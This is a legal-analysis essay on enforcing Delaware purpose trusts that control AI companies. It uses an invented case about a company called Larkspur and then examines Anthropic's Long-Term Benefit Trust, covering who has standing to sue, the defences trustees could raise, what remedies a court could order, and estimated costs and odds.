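A claimant with standing must still show that the trustees breached the trust and ask for an order that would remedy the breach. The newspaper's enforcers would find this fairly easy if the trustees agreed to sell to the rich buyer, because a judge can block a single forbidden sale. It is harder to challenge trustees who hold a share and vote it badly year after year.

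### An invented case

In this invented example, five trustees hold a control share in Larkspur, a company that builds AI models. The share lets them elect four of the company's seven directors each June, but it pays no dividends and has no resale value. Delaware law governs the trust. Under the deed, the trustees "may elect only directors committed to outside safety tests before each release".

Last year Larkspur released three models and skipped the outside tests on two of them. All four of the trust's directors approved those two releases. In June the trustees re-elected them, with one trustee voting against. The trust's enforcer, a retired engineer, wants the trustees to replace the directors.

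### Demanding the records

The enforcer should start by writing to the trustees. A Delaware enforcer generally has to ask for information, so she should request the minutes of the June vote, anything the trustees knew about the two releases, and their correspondence with the four directors. She should also ask how each director met the deed's condition. If the trustees give reasons, she learns their defence before she has spent much money, and a failure to give any is some evidence that they never considered the condition.

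Even the annual report that enforcers receive under the Uniform Trust Code might say nothing about the vote.

The enforcer will not be able to see some papers. Under the Delaware Code, trustees who expect a claim can hire lawyers with the trust's money and keep the advice confidential, unless the deed provides otherwise. If the trustees ignore the letter, the court can order them to account. If the lawsuit survives an early challenge, the enforcer can also demand documents and question the trustees under oath.

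Anyone considering a claim against the trustees should be careful about what they write before bringing it. A person who consents to a breach, knowing their rights and the important facts, normally cannot hold the trustees liable for it later. If they had replied "sounds fine to me" when told of a vote that breached the trust, the trustees would quote the email in court.

### Identifying the breached term

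The petition has to connect the trustees' conduct to a duty they owed. The Delaware Code's *Liability of Trustees and Rights of Persons Dealing With Trustee* defines a breach of trust as a violation of a duty that the trustee owes "to a beneficiary". A purpose trust may have no beneficiary, and the Delaware General Assembly did not change this definition when it rewrote the rules on purpose trusts in 2025. The trustees of such a trust could therefore argue that they cannot commit a breach.

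A judge would probably reject that argument, because it would make the enforcer's right to enforce the trust worthless. Still, the enforcer should also rely directly on section 3556, which gives her that right and restricts the trust's property to its intended use.

Her main claim is that the trustees had no power to elect directors who lacked the required commitment. If the minutes support it, she can add that the trustees never considered the testing record. She doesn't need to prove dishonesty to win on the main claim, so she should allege it only if she has evidence.

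The trustees will probably answer that the four directors sincerely believe in outside tests and skipped two because of urgent deadlines. That might work for one missed test. It is much less convincing for two out of three, but the trustees could still argue about the meaning of "committed". A better deed would bar anyone who had voted to release an untested model, because the enforcer could then prove her case from the board's minutes.

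The trustees are also likely to ask for dismissal before trial. The judge then assumes that the petition's specific allegations are true and asks whether they could conceivably support a claim. Vague complaints do not meet this standard. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Douglas W. du Pont v. Wilmington Trust Company* (2017), a beneficiary complained of "minimal contact" with the trustee's advisers and one miscalculated payment. Vice Chancellor Slights found that this did not amount to indifference or unfitness. Larkspur's enforcer should therefore include in the petition the date of each release, the missing test and each director's vote.

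### The court's review of discretion

Trust deeds often leave decisions to the trustees' discretion. Section 3315(a) of the Delaware Code treats such a decision as proper unless the trustees abused their discretion within the meaning of section 187 of the Second Restatement of Trusts (1959). Section 3315(a) expressly rejects the Third Restatement's test, under which judges can more easily overturn an unreasonable decision.

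Flubacher's *How Delaware Courts Review Trustee Discretion* explains that if the deed sets no standard for the decision, a court steps in only when the trustees acted dishonestly or from an improper motive. Even if the deed does set a standard, the settlor can excuse the trustees from acting reasonably by calling their discretion "absolute" or "uncontrolled". But trustees must make the decision themselves. If they simply approve a list of directors that Larkspur's chief executive sends them, they may have abused their discretion by failing to use it.

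The wording of the deed therefore determines how much the enforcer has to prove.

| Wording of the deed | Question for the judge | A winning case against Larkspur's trustees |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit | Did the trustees cross it? | They elected someone who opposes outside tests |
| A standard, with ordinary discretion | Could reasonable trustees have thought the standard met? | The deed requires "substantial safety experience", and they chose someone with none |
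| Unrestricted or "absolute" discretion | Did they decide honestly, for a proper reason and for themselves? | A trustee sold her vote for a consulting contract |

The middle row is somewhat uncertain. Before section 3315 took effect in 2008, Delaware judges also asked whether a decision was arbitrary or unreasonable, and Flubacher thought it was not yet clear how far the section had displaced those cases. Morris Nichols repeated the narrow test in 2025, but only for discretion that the deed does not limit.

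Section 814 of the Uniform Trust Code requires even trustees with "absolute" discretion to act in good faith and in accordance with the terms and purposes of the trust.

Under Delaware's approach, a claim can fail even when the claimant has lost a lot of money. In *Merrill Lynch Trust Company, FSB v. Mary F.C. Campbell* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2009), a woman in her seventies had put most of her savings into a trust that paid her 10% of its value each year. The trustee kept more than 90% of the fund in shares from August 2000 to August 2002. The trust was worth $943,000 at the end of 1999 and $356,000 three years later. After a trial, Vice Chancellor Noble held that the trustee had generally stayed within its broad discretion.

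Larkspur's enforcer has a better case than Campbell because she argues that the deed did not permit the trustees' choice, so she does not have to show that they chose poorly among permitted options. The trustees' best reply is that the deed left it to them to judge who counts as "committed". The minutes are the most important evidence on this point. The judge may defer to the trustees if they questioned each director about the two releases and believed the answers, but if they never raised the subject, they made no judgment to which the judge could defer.

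### Defences

Many deeds contain an exculpation clause, which excuses trustees from personal liability. A Delaware deed can excuse anything short of wilful misconduct. Trustees who re-elected the directors without checking the testing record were careless and perhaps reckless, but such a clause would protect them. Section 1008 of the Uniform Trust Code does not let a deed excuse bad faith or "reckless indifference to the purposes of the trust", so the same trustees might have to pay in a state that follows the code.

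An ordinary exculpation clause matters less if the enforcer wants an order instead of money, because a judge can order the trustees to obey the deed without making them pay for past breaches. The enforcer should still read the clause closely. A Delaware deed can also restrict the grounds for removing a trustee, although it cannot prevent removal for wilful misconduct.

Trustees can also rely on section 3586, which protects those who followed the written deed in good faith. It does not protect trustees who ignored the deed's main condition. It would help if the deed also let them accept a director's signed promise as proof of commitment, and they had collected four. The Uniform Trust Code has a similar defence but requires the trustees' reliance on the deed to be reasonable.

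Section 3586 refers only to liability "to a beneficiary", so the enforcer might argue that it does not apply to her claim. That argument could backfire, because she needs the judge to overlook the same words in the definition of a breach of trust.

Time limits are a more serious danger. Under section 3585, a claimant has one year to sue after receiving a report that adequately discloses the facts behind the claim. A report is adequate if it should have prompted a reasonable person to ask questions. Suppose the trustees' annual report names the four directors but does not mention the tests. If newspapers have already covered the untested releases, the trustees can argue that the names alone were enough to start the one-year period. Their answer to the enforcer's letter might start it too. Under the Uniform Trust Code, the report must also state how long the recipient has to sue, but Delaware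 requires this only in a departing trustee's report, which can cut the time to 120 days.

If the trustees never send a report, section 3585 allows five years to sue from the date the trustee leaves office or the trust ends. The enforcer may have less time, because the section preserves other time limits. Noble dismissed Campbell's claims about how Merrill Lynch persuaded her to create the trust because she brought them more than three years after the events. A judge could borrow the same three-year limit for a claim against Larkspur's trustees.

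It is also unclear whether a new enforcer gets her own year to sue if an earlier enforcer received the report and did nothing. The section counts from the date when "the person" was sent the report, which suggests that she does. The trustees would answer that the report went to the office and not to the individual. A founder can avoid much of this trouble by extending the one-year period in the deed. Unlike the newspaper's enforcers, Larkspur's enforcer can challenge the next vote if she misses the deadline for one, because the trustees vote every June.

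### Why damages do little

Section 3582 lets a beneficiary claim the amount needed to restore the trust's value, the trustee's profit from the breach, or another sum that the court chooses. Even if a judge let the enforcer use that section, the first two measures would usually produce nothing. The control share had no market value before or after the vote, and the trustees made no profit. The third would require the judge to put a monetary value on two missing safety tests. The claim against the protector J. Michael Ponder failed because nobody could prove what his inaction had cost, even though that trust, unlike this one, held money.

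Any damages would also go to the trust, which does not run Larkspur's tests. The exception is a trustee who profited from her position. If a trustee took a $200,000 consulting contract from Larkspur in return for her vote, the court could make her hand over the money, which would give other trustees a reason to refuse such offers.

### What the court can order instead

Section 3581 lets the Court of Chancery make many kinds of orders and grant "any other appropriate relief". The court can also make a declaration, a formal ruling on what the deed requires.

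| Order | What it would do at Larkspur | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Settle what "committed" means for future votes | Trustees who ignore it force the enforcer to return to court |
| Injunction | Forbid the trustees to re-elect the four directors next June | The four stay on the board until then |
| Order to act | Make the trustees use the share to replace the four now | The share may carry no right to remove directors early |
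| Setting aside the vote | Undo the June election | Larkspur and the directors would have to join the case, and the board has made decisions since June |
| Special fiduciary | Put someone else in charge of the share | A judge will want strong evidence before doing this ahead of a trial |
| Removal of trustees | Let new trustees choose the directors | The deed may let the remaining trustees choose their new colleagues |

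The enforcer should ask for a declaration and an order to act. The declaration prevents the trustees from choosing four similar directors, and the order gives them a deadline. Trustees who disobey an order are in contempt of court and risk fines or jail. The judge will probably let the trustees choose the new directors, as long as they comply with the deed.

Because the enforcer is suing the trustees and not the company, none of these orders would require Larkspur to test its models.

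Trustees can ask for a declaration too. Merrill Lynch's trust company started the Campbell case by asking the court to approve its accounts and declare its conduct lawful. Larkspur's trustees could do the same after receiving the enforcer's letter, and she would then have to present her case on their timetable.

Speed matters more when the trustees are selling something, because section 3590 protects a buyer who pays in good faith without knowing that the trustees are exceeding their powers. The newspaper's enforcers should send the rich buyer a copy of the relevant clauses before the sale closes. He would then struggle to claim he didn't know about them, and the court could more easily take the shares back.

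### Removing the trustees

The enforcer can also ask the court to remove trustees under section 3327, which includes breach of trust among the grounds. The Uniform Trust Code requires a "serious" breach, but Delaware's section does not use that word.

Morris James, a Delaware law firm, called the du Pont ruling a "rare decision" on the grounds for removing a trustee. The petitioner relied only on the grounds that do not require a breach, including changed circumstances. The trustee had nearly collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis, and a New York bank had bought it. Slights held that these changes did not justify removal without some effect on the service the trusts received. He also gave weight to the wishes of the trusts' creators, because they had named that trustee and provided no way to remove it.

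Larkspur's enforcer should therefore rely mainly on breach. The settlor's wishes help her more than they helped du Pont, since the settlor chose the testing condition as well as the trustees. Even so, a judge may hesitate to remove four people over one vote and may prefer to order them to vote again. Her case would be much stronger if there were a second violation after a declaration.

She also has to consider who would replace any trustees the court removes. A court will normally follow the deed's own procedure for choosing new trustees, which may let the remaining trustees fill vacancies. In that case, if the judge removes only two of the four, the other two can outvote the dissenter and appoint their friends. If the judge removes all four, the dissenter chooses the successors alone.

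A written dissent protects a trustee from liability for the vote itself, but she can still be liable for failing to try to prevent a breach. Joining the enforcer's request for removal would be good evidence that she tried.

### Who pays the lawyers

Each side normally pays its own lawyers in an American court. In trust cases, however, section 3584 says the judge may order another party or the trust to pay costs and lawyers' fees "as justice and equity may require". The Uniform Trust Code has the same rule.

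The trustees have an advantage while the case continues because they can pay their lawyers from the trust. If the court finds a breach, it may make them repay the money. In the Campbell case, the trustee used trust money to try to stop Campbell from taking her complaint against its sister company to arbitration. Noble disallowed some payments connected with the arbitration, although Campbell lost most of her other claims.

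Larkspur's trust owns only the control share, so an award of fees from the trust would be worthless. The enforcer would need an award against the trustees personally, and they may have acted honestly. She might also have to pay their fees, especially if the judge thinks she sued in bad faith.

### Timeline, budget and odds

Recent family trust disputes suggest that a case that goes to trial takes at least two years. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Barry E. Pepper v. Laurie L. Dunton* (2024), the complaint was filed in July 2022 and the post-trial report came in November 2024. In the same court's *Stephen J. Palumbo v. Gregory M. Palumbo* (2026), two siblings seeking to remove their brother as co-trustee filed an amended petition in August 2024 and received the court's report two years later, after a change of trial date delayed the case by more than four months. Du Pont waited almost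 a year before his petition was dismissed.

The table applies a similar timetable to Larkspur. The costs and odds are invented estimates, and the total matches the $700,000 budget for the newspaper's enforcers.

| Stage | Months after the June vote | Enforcer's cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and investigation | 0 to 2 | $25,000 | |
| Petition and request for a temporary order | 3 to 4 | $90,000 | 25% for the temporary order |
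| Trustees' request for dismissal | 5 to 9 | $75,000 | 85% that the case continues |
| Documents, witnesses and experts | 10 to 18 | $320,000 | |
| Trial and written arguments | 19 to 22 | $190,000 | 75% that she proves a breach |
| Decision and final order | 25 to 28 | | 80% that the order changes the board or the trustees |

The temporary order is unlikely because the four directors are already in office, and judges prefer temporary orders that keep things as they are. She can continue without one. Her overall chance of a useful final order is 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80, or about 51%.

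The delay reduces what she wins, because by month 28 the trustees will have held two more elections and Larkspur, at three models a year, will have released about seven more models. She should ask the court for an early decision without a trial, which is possible if the important facts are undisputed. Nobody is likely to deny the release dates or the missing tests. If the judge agrees that only the meaning of "committed" is in dispute, the case might take a year and cost less than half as much.

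### The same claim under "advance safe AI"

Suppose the deed has no testing condition and says only that the trustees must use the share to "advance safe AI". Everything else is the same, including the two skipped tests and the June vote.

The trustees can now say that the four directors are the best people to keep a careful company ahead of careless rivals. They can add that Larkspur tested both models internally and that a delay would have lost customers to a competitor that does no testing. The enforcer may think these are bad reasons, and an expert may agree with her. But the deed does not mention outside tests, so the trustees have not broken any fixed limit in it. Under section 3315(a), a judge who disagrees with the trustees must still leave their decision alone if they made it honestly, for a proper reason and using their own judgment.

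A letter from the founder probably would not save the claim. Delaware lets trustees consider a "letter of wishes", a separate document explaining what the settlor intended. Suppose Larkspur's founder wrote, on the day she signed the deed, that "safe" meant tested by an outside laboratory. The trustees may follow the letter, but it does not bind them, and the judge cannot infer an abuse of discretion from their failure to follow it. To make that definition binding, the founder needed to put it in the deed.

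The enforcer could still win if she found evidence of a bribe, or meeting records showing that the trustees approved the chief executive's list in two minutes without discussion. Proving the lack of discussion might achieve very little, because the judge could order the trustees to consider the matter properly, and they could then do so and re-elect the same four directors.

A reasonable guess is that she has a 35% chance of surviving the request for dismissal, a 20% chance of then proving a breach, and a 60% chance that the resulting order makes a difference. That gives her about a 4% chance of a useful order. The Uniform Trust Code would improve the odds a little, because she could argue that the vote was contrary to the trust's purpose. But the trustees could defend almost any experienced director as someone who will "advance safe AI".

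### Why a claimant who recovers nothing rarely sues

Suppose the enforcer has to pay for the case herself. She spends $190,000 if the judge dismisses it early and $700,000 if it goes to trial. If she obtains a useful order, assume an even chance that the judge also makes the trustees repay 70% of her costs, or $490,000. She receives no other money, because she does not benefit financially from a better board at Larkspur.

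| | Deed with the testing condition | Deed to "advance safe AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending | $623,500 | $368,500 |
| Average repayment by the trustees | $125,000 | $10,300 |
| Average loss | $498,500 | $358,200 |
| Chance of a useful order | 51% | 4.2% |
| Average loss divided by that chance | about $980,000 | about $8.5 million |

Even with the better deed and a slightly better than 50% chance of winning, she should expect to lose about half a million dollars. The last row shows how much the order would have to be worth to her for suing to make sense. Some foundations might pay $980,000 to change the board of an AI company, but very few would pay $8.5 million.

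Someone with a personal stake may have more to gain from suing. In the Delaware Court of Chancery case *W. Charles Paradee, III v. Eleanor Clement Paradee* (2010), a trust held a life insurance policy meant to pay a man about $1.15 million after his grandfather and step-grandmother died. The step-grandmother made herself trustee, the policy lapsed, and the grandson sued and won. A claimant with $1.15 million at stake and the same costs and odds as Larkspur's enforcer could expect a net gain of about $88,000.

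Sharing the cost of a lawsuit is difficult even when enough people care. If 20 people would each pay $50,000 for a better board at Larkspur, together they value the order at $1 million, which is just enough to justify the lawsuit. But each benefits whether or not they contribute, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. A reserve that only the enforcer can spend solves this problem because the founder has already provided the money.

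## Testing whether an AI company's safety mission can be enforced: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Larkspur's trust resembles a real one, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and the trustees of the LTBT, a Delaware purpose trust, elect most of its directors. Anthropic created the trust to help keep the company to its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. If the trustees neglected that mission, someone would have to take them to court, and few people seem to have both the right and a reason to sue.

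### How power over Anthropic is divided

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) owns the only Class T share in Anthropic. The share pays nothing and has no expiry date, but it lets the trustees elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to go public, describes its four other classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
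|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes four directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, which elects the other three directors |
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | The remaining 49.9% of that vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |

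The founders therefore control most stockholder votes but not the board. Their special share ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

The LTBT has five trustee positions. In late October 2026 it had four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
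- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, gave up the fifth trustee position in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the job affected what he did as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to work for the company may be less independent, because they have a reason not to upset its managers. A trust deed can reduce this risk by barring trustees from such jobs for a few years after they leave the trust.

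The trustees choose their fellow trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

Accounts differ on how much the trustees can do besides electing directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can stop company decisions. The published terms support only a right to advance notice of certain major steps, not a veto. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. A claim that the trustees neglected the mission would therefore nearly always concern the directors they chose, kept or failed to choose.

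### Who may enforce the trust

The fullest public account of who can sue is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (October 2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust. They wrote that the trust agreement allows both Anthropic itself and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough to enforce the trust. They did not give the required percentage or period.

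That account is three years old. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that the agreement was still unpublished on 7 October 2026. Anthropic filed its S-1 later that month. The summary at the front covers the trustees' power over the board but not who may sue the trustees. It is unconfirmed whether the rest of the S-1, its amendments or its exhibits restate or change the 2023 terms, so anyone planning a claim should look for the agreement there before relying on the 2023 list.

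Delaware law may add others to that list. As an officeholder, a trustee can ask the Court of Chancery to remove another trustee. This would include the LTBT's "Administrative Trustee", a Delaware trust institution whose job is to keep the trust under Delaware law and in Delaware's courts. With such a limited role, it is unlikely to petition the court over AI safety.

An Anthropic safety researcher might also petition for a new enforcer under section 3556, since her interest in the purpose goes beyond the general public's. But the agreement may bar petitions, and the office is not vacant because Anthropic is already available as an enforcer. She would have to persuade a judge that Anthropic is unfit for the role, perhaps because its board depends on the trustees.

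Members of the public have no such argument. Two attorneys general supervise OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a charity, but the LTBT almost certainly isn't a charity, because its purpose includes the financial interests of Anthropic's stockholders.

The 2025 changes to section 3556 made enforcers fiduciaries by default, which may also affect the enforcers Anthropic chose in 2023. If the default covers a group of investors with a right to sue, they would have to use that right for the trust's purpose and not only for their own profit. However, the agreement may exclude the default, and it is unclear whether a group that merely qualifies to sue holds the office of enforcer.

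### Who would want to sue

Anthropic's board would normally decide whether the company sues. The trustees choose a majority of the board, four of its seven directors, and can remove them. Any of those four who voted to sue the trustees could therefore lose their seat before the case began.

Large stockholders do not depend on the trustees. Zinner puts Amazon's stake after the public offering at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares. Both hold non-voting Class N stock, but the lawyers described the test as a share of Anthropic's "equity", so non-voting shares may count. Either company could probably afford a lawsuit easily. But both also sell computing capacity to Anthropic, and they earn more when it builds and sells more AI. They therefore have much more reason to sue trustees who slow the company down than trustees who let it hurry.

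Investors who bought in the November offering have held their shares for a few weeks, so most of them probably do not yet meet the required holding period, whatever its length. The rule sensibly keeps out a raider who buys a large stake to attack the trust, but it also keeps out a foundation that buys shares because it is worried about a decision the trustees have just made.

The seven founders may well qualify to sue as a group. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Together they therefore own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, and they have owned it since long before the offering. They also chose the mission. However, they run the company, so to sue the trustees for being too easy on management, they would have to argue that they themselves had been supervised too loosely.

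The 2023 list does not include employees, although employees who together own enough stock might qualify. Employees may be the first to learn that the company has dropped a safety test, but they risk their jobs by complaining. The list also excludes the people a dangerous AI system might harm.

### Can stockholders overrule the trustees?

A person who can rewrite a trust's terms does not need to sue its trustees. Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the terms of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Zinner dates that to February 2026. A supermajority of stockholders can also make changes without the trustees' consent, though the required supermajority grows over time.

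Stein-Perlman argues in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the best-known criticism of the LTBT, that if stockholders can overrule, change or abolish the trust, the trustees may be unable to do anything that stockholders strongly oppose. When he wrote, Anthropic had not published the details that would settle the question, and the trustees did not yet have their board majority. They have since elected well-known directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, but none of those appointments is known to have gone against the stockholders' wishes, so his main point still stands.

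How easily shareholders could approve a change depends on the threshold and on which shares count. If 85% of all shares, including non-voting shares, must approve it, Amazon and Google would need holders of another 57% to join them, and holders of slightly more than 15% could block it. If the threshold is two thirds, the two companies would need less than 39% more. If the threshold is measured in votes, including those of the founders' special share, no supermajority is possible without the founders, because they have 50.1% of the votes.

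The public offering has probably given the founders more power to overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trustees if they act together. A few weeks earlier, loops had found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let other stockholders do so. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent, so loops reasoned that any override must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Both readings can be right, because Anthropic planned a new charter for the offering. An analysis of the LTBT from before November 2026 may therefore be wrong about who can overrule the trustees.

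Anthropic's lawyers defend the override as a form of accountability. The trustees appoint one another, and without an outside check they could drift from the trust's purpose for decades. One-year terms make them reconsider each other regularly, and they must consult the company about new trustees. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic also called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend the design to others. Keeping a way to correct an experiment is reasonable, but the override makes the trustees accountable to the company and its investors. It does little for someone who fears that the trustees will be too accommodating towards both.

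The stockholders' right to "enforce" the trust probably doesn't give them another way to overrule it, as some readers thought, because an enforcer has to prove a breach. Stockholders cannot use the clause to replace trustees merely because they dislike a decision. The threat to the trustees' independence comes from the amendment power instead.

The third reply is that investors are proper enforcers because the trust is partly for them. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees must see that Anthropic balances its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public benefit mission. This is a good answer to the complaint that investors should not enforce the trust. But this balancing duty also makes the purpose much harder to enforce, because trustees can defend nearly any choice as a reasonable balance.

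Formal power may not be enough to enforce the mission. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. Trustees who tried to change Anthropic's leadership could face the same pressure without anyone amending the trust or filing a lawsuit.

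### Four possible disputes

The table gives rough guesses about four disputes. The guesses assume that somebody with standing sues and can afford to finish the case, and that the trust agreement has no special rule on the disputed issue.

| What happens | Best-placed claimant | Defendant | Chance of a useful order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trustees leave a board seat empty | A dissenting trustee | The trustees | 5% after six months, 60% after two unexplained years |
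| The trustees re-elect directors who broke a safety commitment | A dissenting trustee or the founders | The trustees | 4% |
| The company withholds information from the trustees | The trustees | Anthropic | 65% |
| The trustees put safety ahead of profit | A group of large investors | The trustees | 5% |

### The trustees leave a board seat empty

This has already happened for a time. Jay Kreps, one of the directors elected by the trustees, resigned in May 2026, and loops reported in October that his seat was still empty. That left three directors chosen by the trustees and three chosen by stockholders, so the trustees' directors were not a majority. Under the charter then in force, a chief executive who was a director and had no conflict of interest could break a tie, which gave Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the deciding vote.

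An enforcer would argue that the trustees hold their power to elect directors for a purpose and cannot leave it unused. The judge would not have to evaluate an AI model to decide this claim, as most complaints about safety would require. The date of the resignation is public, and the judge can order the trustees to fill the seat by a deadline while leaving the choice of person to them.

The outcome depends on how long the seat stayed empty. Five months is an ordinary length for a search, and a candidate must be qualified and free of conflicts of interest involving Anthropic's customers or rivals. Zinner also notes that filling one of the four seats requires additional approval. If that was the empty seat, the trustees might have had a candidate whom somebody else rejected. If the seat stayed empty for two years without a good reason, however, the trustees would struggle to show that they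 had used their judgment at all.

Few people would bring the claim. Anthropic could sue only if its divided board agreed, and the chief executive, who might have the deciding vote, gains influence from the vacancy. A court might treat that as a conflict of interest, in which case the board would remain tied and the company would not sue. Investors have no obvious financial reason to want another director chosen by the trustees. The remaining possible claimant is a trustee whom the others have outvoted. She could first write to her colleagues proposing a candidate and a date for the vote, and the letter would also be evidence for a petition.

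### The trustees re-elect directors who broke a safety commitment

Suppose Anthropic publicly promises to finish a safety test before releasing any new model. The board learns that a competitor is about to launch, and the four directors elected by the trustees approve releasing a model without the test. The trustees know this and keep all four in office.

The claim resembles the one against Larkspur's trustees, except that Larkspur's deed contained a testing condition. Here the company made the promise, and nothing in the published terms requires the trustees to remove a director who breaks it. An enforcer would have to argue that keeping the directors went against the LTBT's broad purpose. The trustees could defend their choice much as Larkspur's trustees could under the deed to "advance safe AI".

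The odds under Delaware's narrow review of trustees' discretion are therefore close to the 4% estimated for that deed. They might be lower, because the LTBT's purpose also names the investors who profited from the early release.

Anthropic's trustees can generally remove the directors they chose, whereas Larkspur's trustees might have had no power to remove directors before the next election. So if an enforcer won, a judge could make Anthropic's trustees reconsider their choice of directors at once.

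Evidence of a bribe or of a vote without discussion could improve the odds of proving a breach, but it would be in the trust's own papers, which outsiders will not see. The named enforcer most likely to see them is the company, and it approved the release. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without much technical knowledge depend on Anthropic to explain why a test was unnecessary, and a judge will not find a breach merely because the trustees believed a plausible explanation.

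Anthropic could make this claim much stronger by adding a sentence to the trust agreement. The sentence could, for example, require the trustees to publish their reasons within 60 days whenever they keep a director who approved an exception to a published safety commitment. An enforcer could then prove a breach by showing that the trustees had not published any reasons. Under the 2023 amendment rules, the trustees and stockholders could agree to add this requirement.

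### The company withholds information from the trustees

Suppose the trustees hear that an internal test found a dangerous capability, and Anthropic refuses to give them the results. If the trustees sued, they would be enforcing the LTBT's own rights against the company, so it would not matter that the trust has no beneficiaries.

Those rights are fairly strong. Under an agreement that Morley and colleagues describe, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable burden. Neither of these reasons applies well to test results about Anthropic's own model, because the company could remove a customer's name from a report, and sending an existing report takes little effort.

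The charter gives the trustees a separate right to advance notice of certain actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. If the trustees learn of such a transfer before it closes, they can ask for a temporary order delaying it until Anthropic gives proper notice.

The trustees may not need a judge. The directors they elected can demand the results from management, and those directors are a majority of the board if all four of their seats are full. If the directors side with management, the trustees can replace them. A lawsuit makes sense mainly when replacing directors would take too long, or when the trustees want a ruling on what "reasonably appropriate" means.

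The trustees get their resources from Anthropic through the same agreement, and the company might refuse to pay for a lawsuit against itself. The trustees should therefore obtain a litigation reserve while relations are good.

The greater danger is that the trustees never ask. They cannot request the results of a test they have not heard of, and because they have other jobs, they may accept short summaries for years. Somebody would then have to sue them for failing to use their right to information. Anthropic is the enforcer that knows best what the trustees missed, but it is also the party that withheld the information. A large investor might not want the results to come out either, since they could reduce the share price. The 65% estimate applies only if the trustees want the information. If they do not, a claim against them would probably be no more likely to succeed than the one over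 re-elected directors.

### Stockholders challenge the trustees for putting safety first

Suppose the trustees replace three directors who favoured quick releases. The new board delays Anthropic's next model for nine months, customers leave, and the company loses $40 billion in sales. A group of large investors sues the trustees.

This dispute is the most likely of the four to attract a claimant with enough money to sue. The group has lost a great deal, and it has standing if it meets the unpublished test. The trust's purpose also includes the group's financial interests. A group with 5% of a company worth $1.3 trillion owns $65 billion of stock, so a legal bill of several million dollars would hardly matter.

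The claim is still weak. Stockholders' returns are only one of the interests the trustees must see balanced, and the published terms do not require equal weight for each. The trustees win if they can show that they honestly considered the cost of the delay and thought the safety gain justified it. The purpose is broad enough to protect trustees who favour safety as well as those who favour profit.

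The trustees could lose if they decide carelessly. If they record in the minutes that returns to investors are "none of our concern", the group can argue that they ignored part of the purpose. A trustee with a large investment in a rival AI company would be in even more trouble. The trustees should therefore ask for an estimate of the commercial cost before they change the board, and record why they accepted that cost.

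The trustees could also challenge the claimants' motives. If the investors are fiduciaries under the 2025 default, they must not use an enforcer's powers solely to raise the value of their own shares. The investors would reply that protecting stockholders is part of the trust's purpose. No Delaware court seems to have decided this point.

A lawsuit could influence the trustees even if they would win it, because they may be unwilling to spend two years answering questions under oath for a part-time role. An indemnity from Anthropic would make them less afraid of being sued, but only if they trust the company to keep paying even if they have to oppose it. Investors who expect to lose in court can still try to persuade the founders and employees to overrule the trustees.

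### Suing the directors under company law

A stockholder who cannot sue the trustees may be able to sue Anthropic's directors. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance the same three interests regardless of the LTBT. Anthropic has planned for the possible loss of its Class T stock, and directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, according to Reuters reporters in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

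Going public made it far easier to qualify for such a balancing suit. Section 367 of Delaware's company law requires a claimant to hold 2% of the company's stock, but once the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, while it was still private, so 2% was worth about $19 billion. Anthropic completed its public offering on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic 2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) used a "fully diluted" value, which also counts shares that Anthropic may have to issue later. At that value, a 2% stake would be worth about $30 billion.

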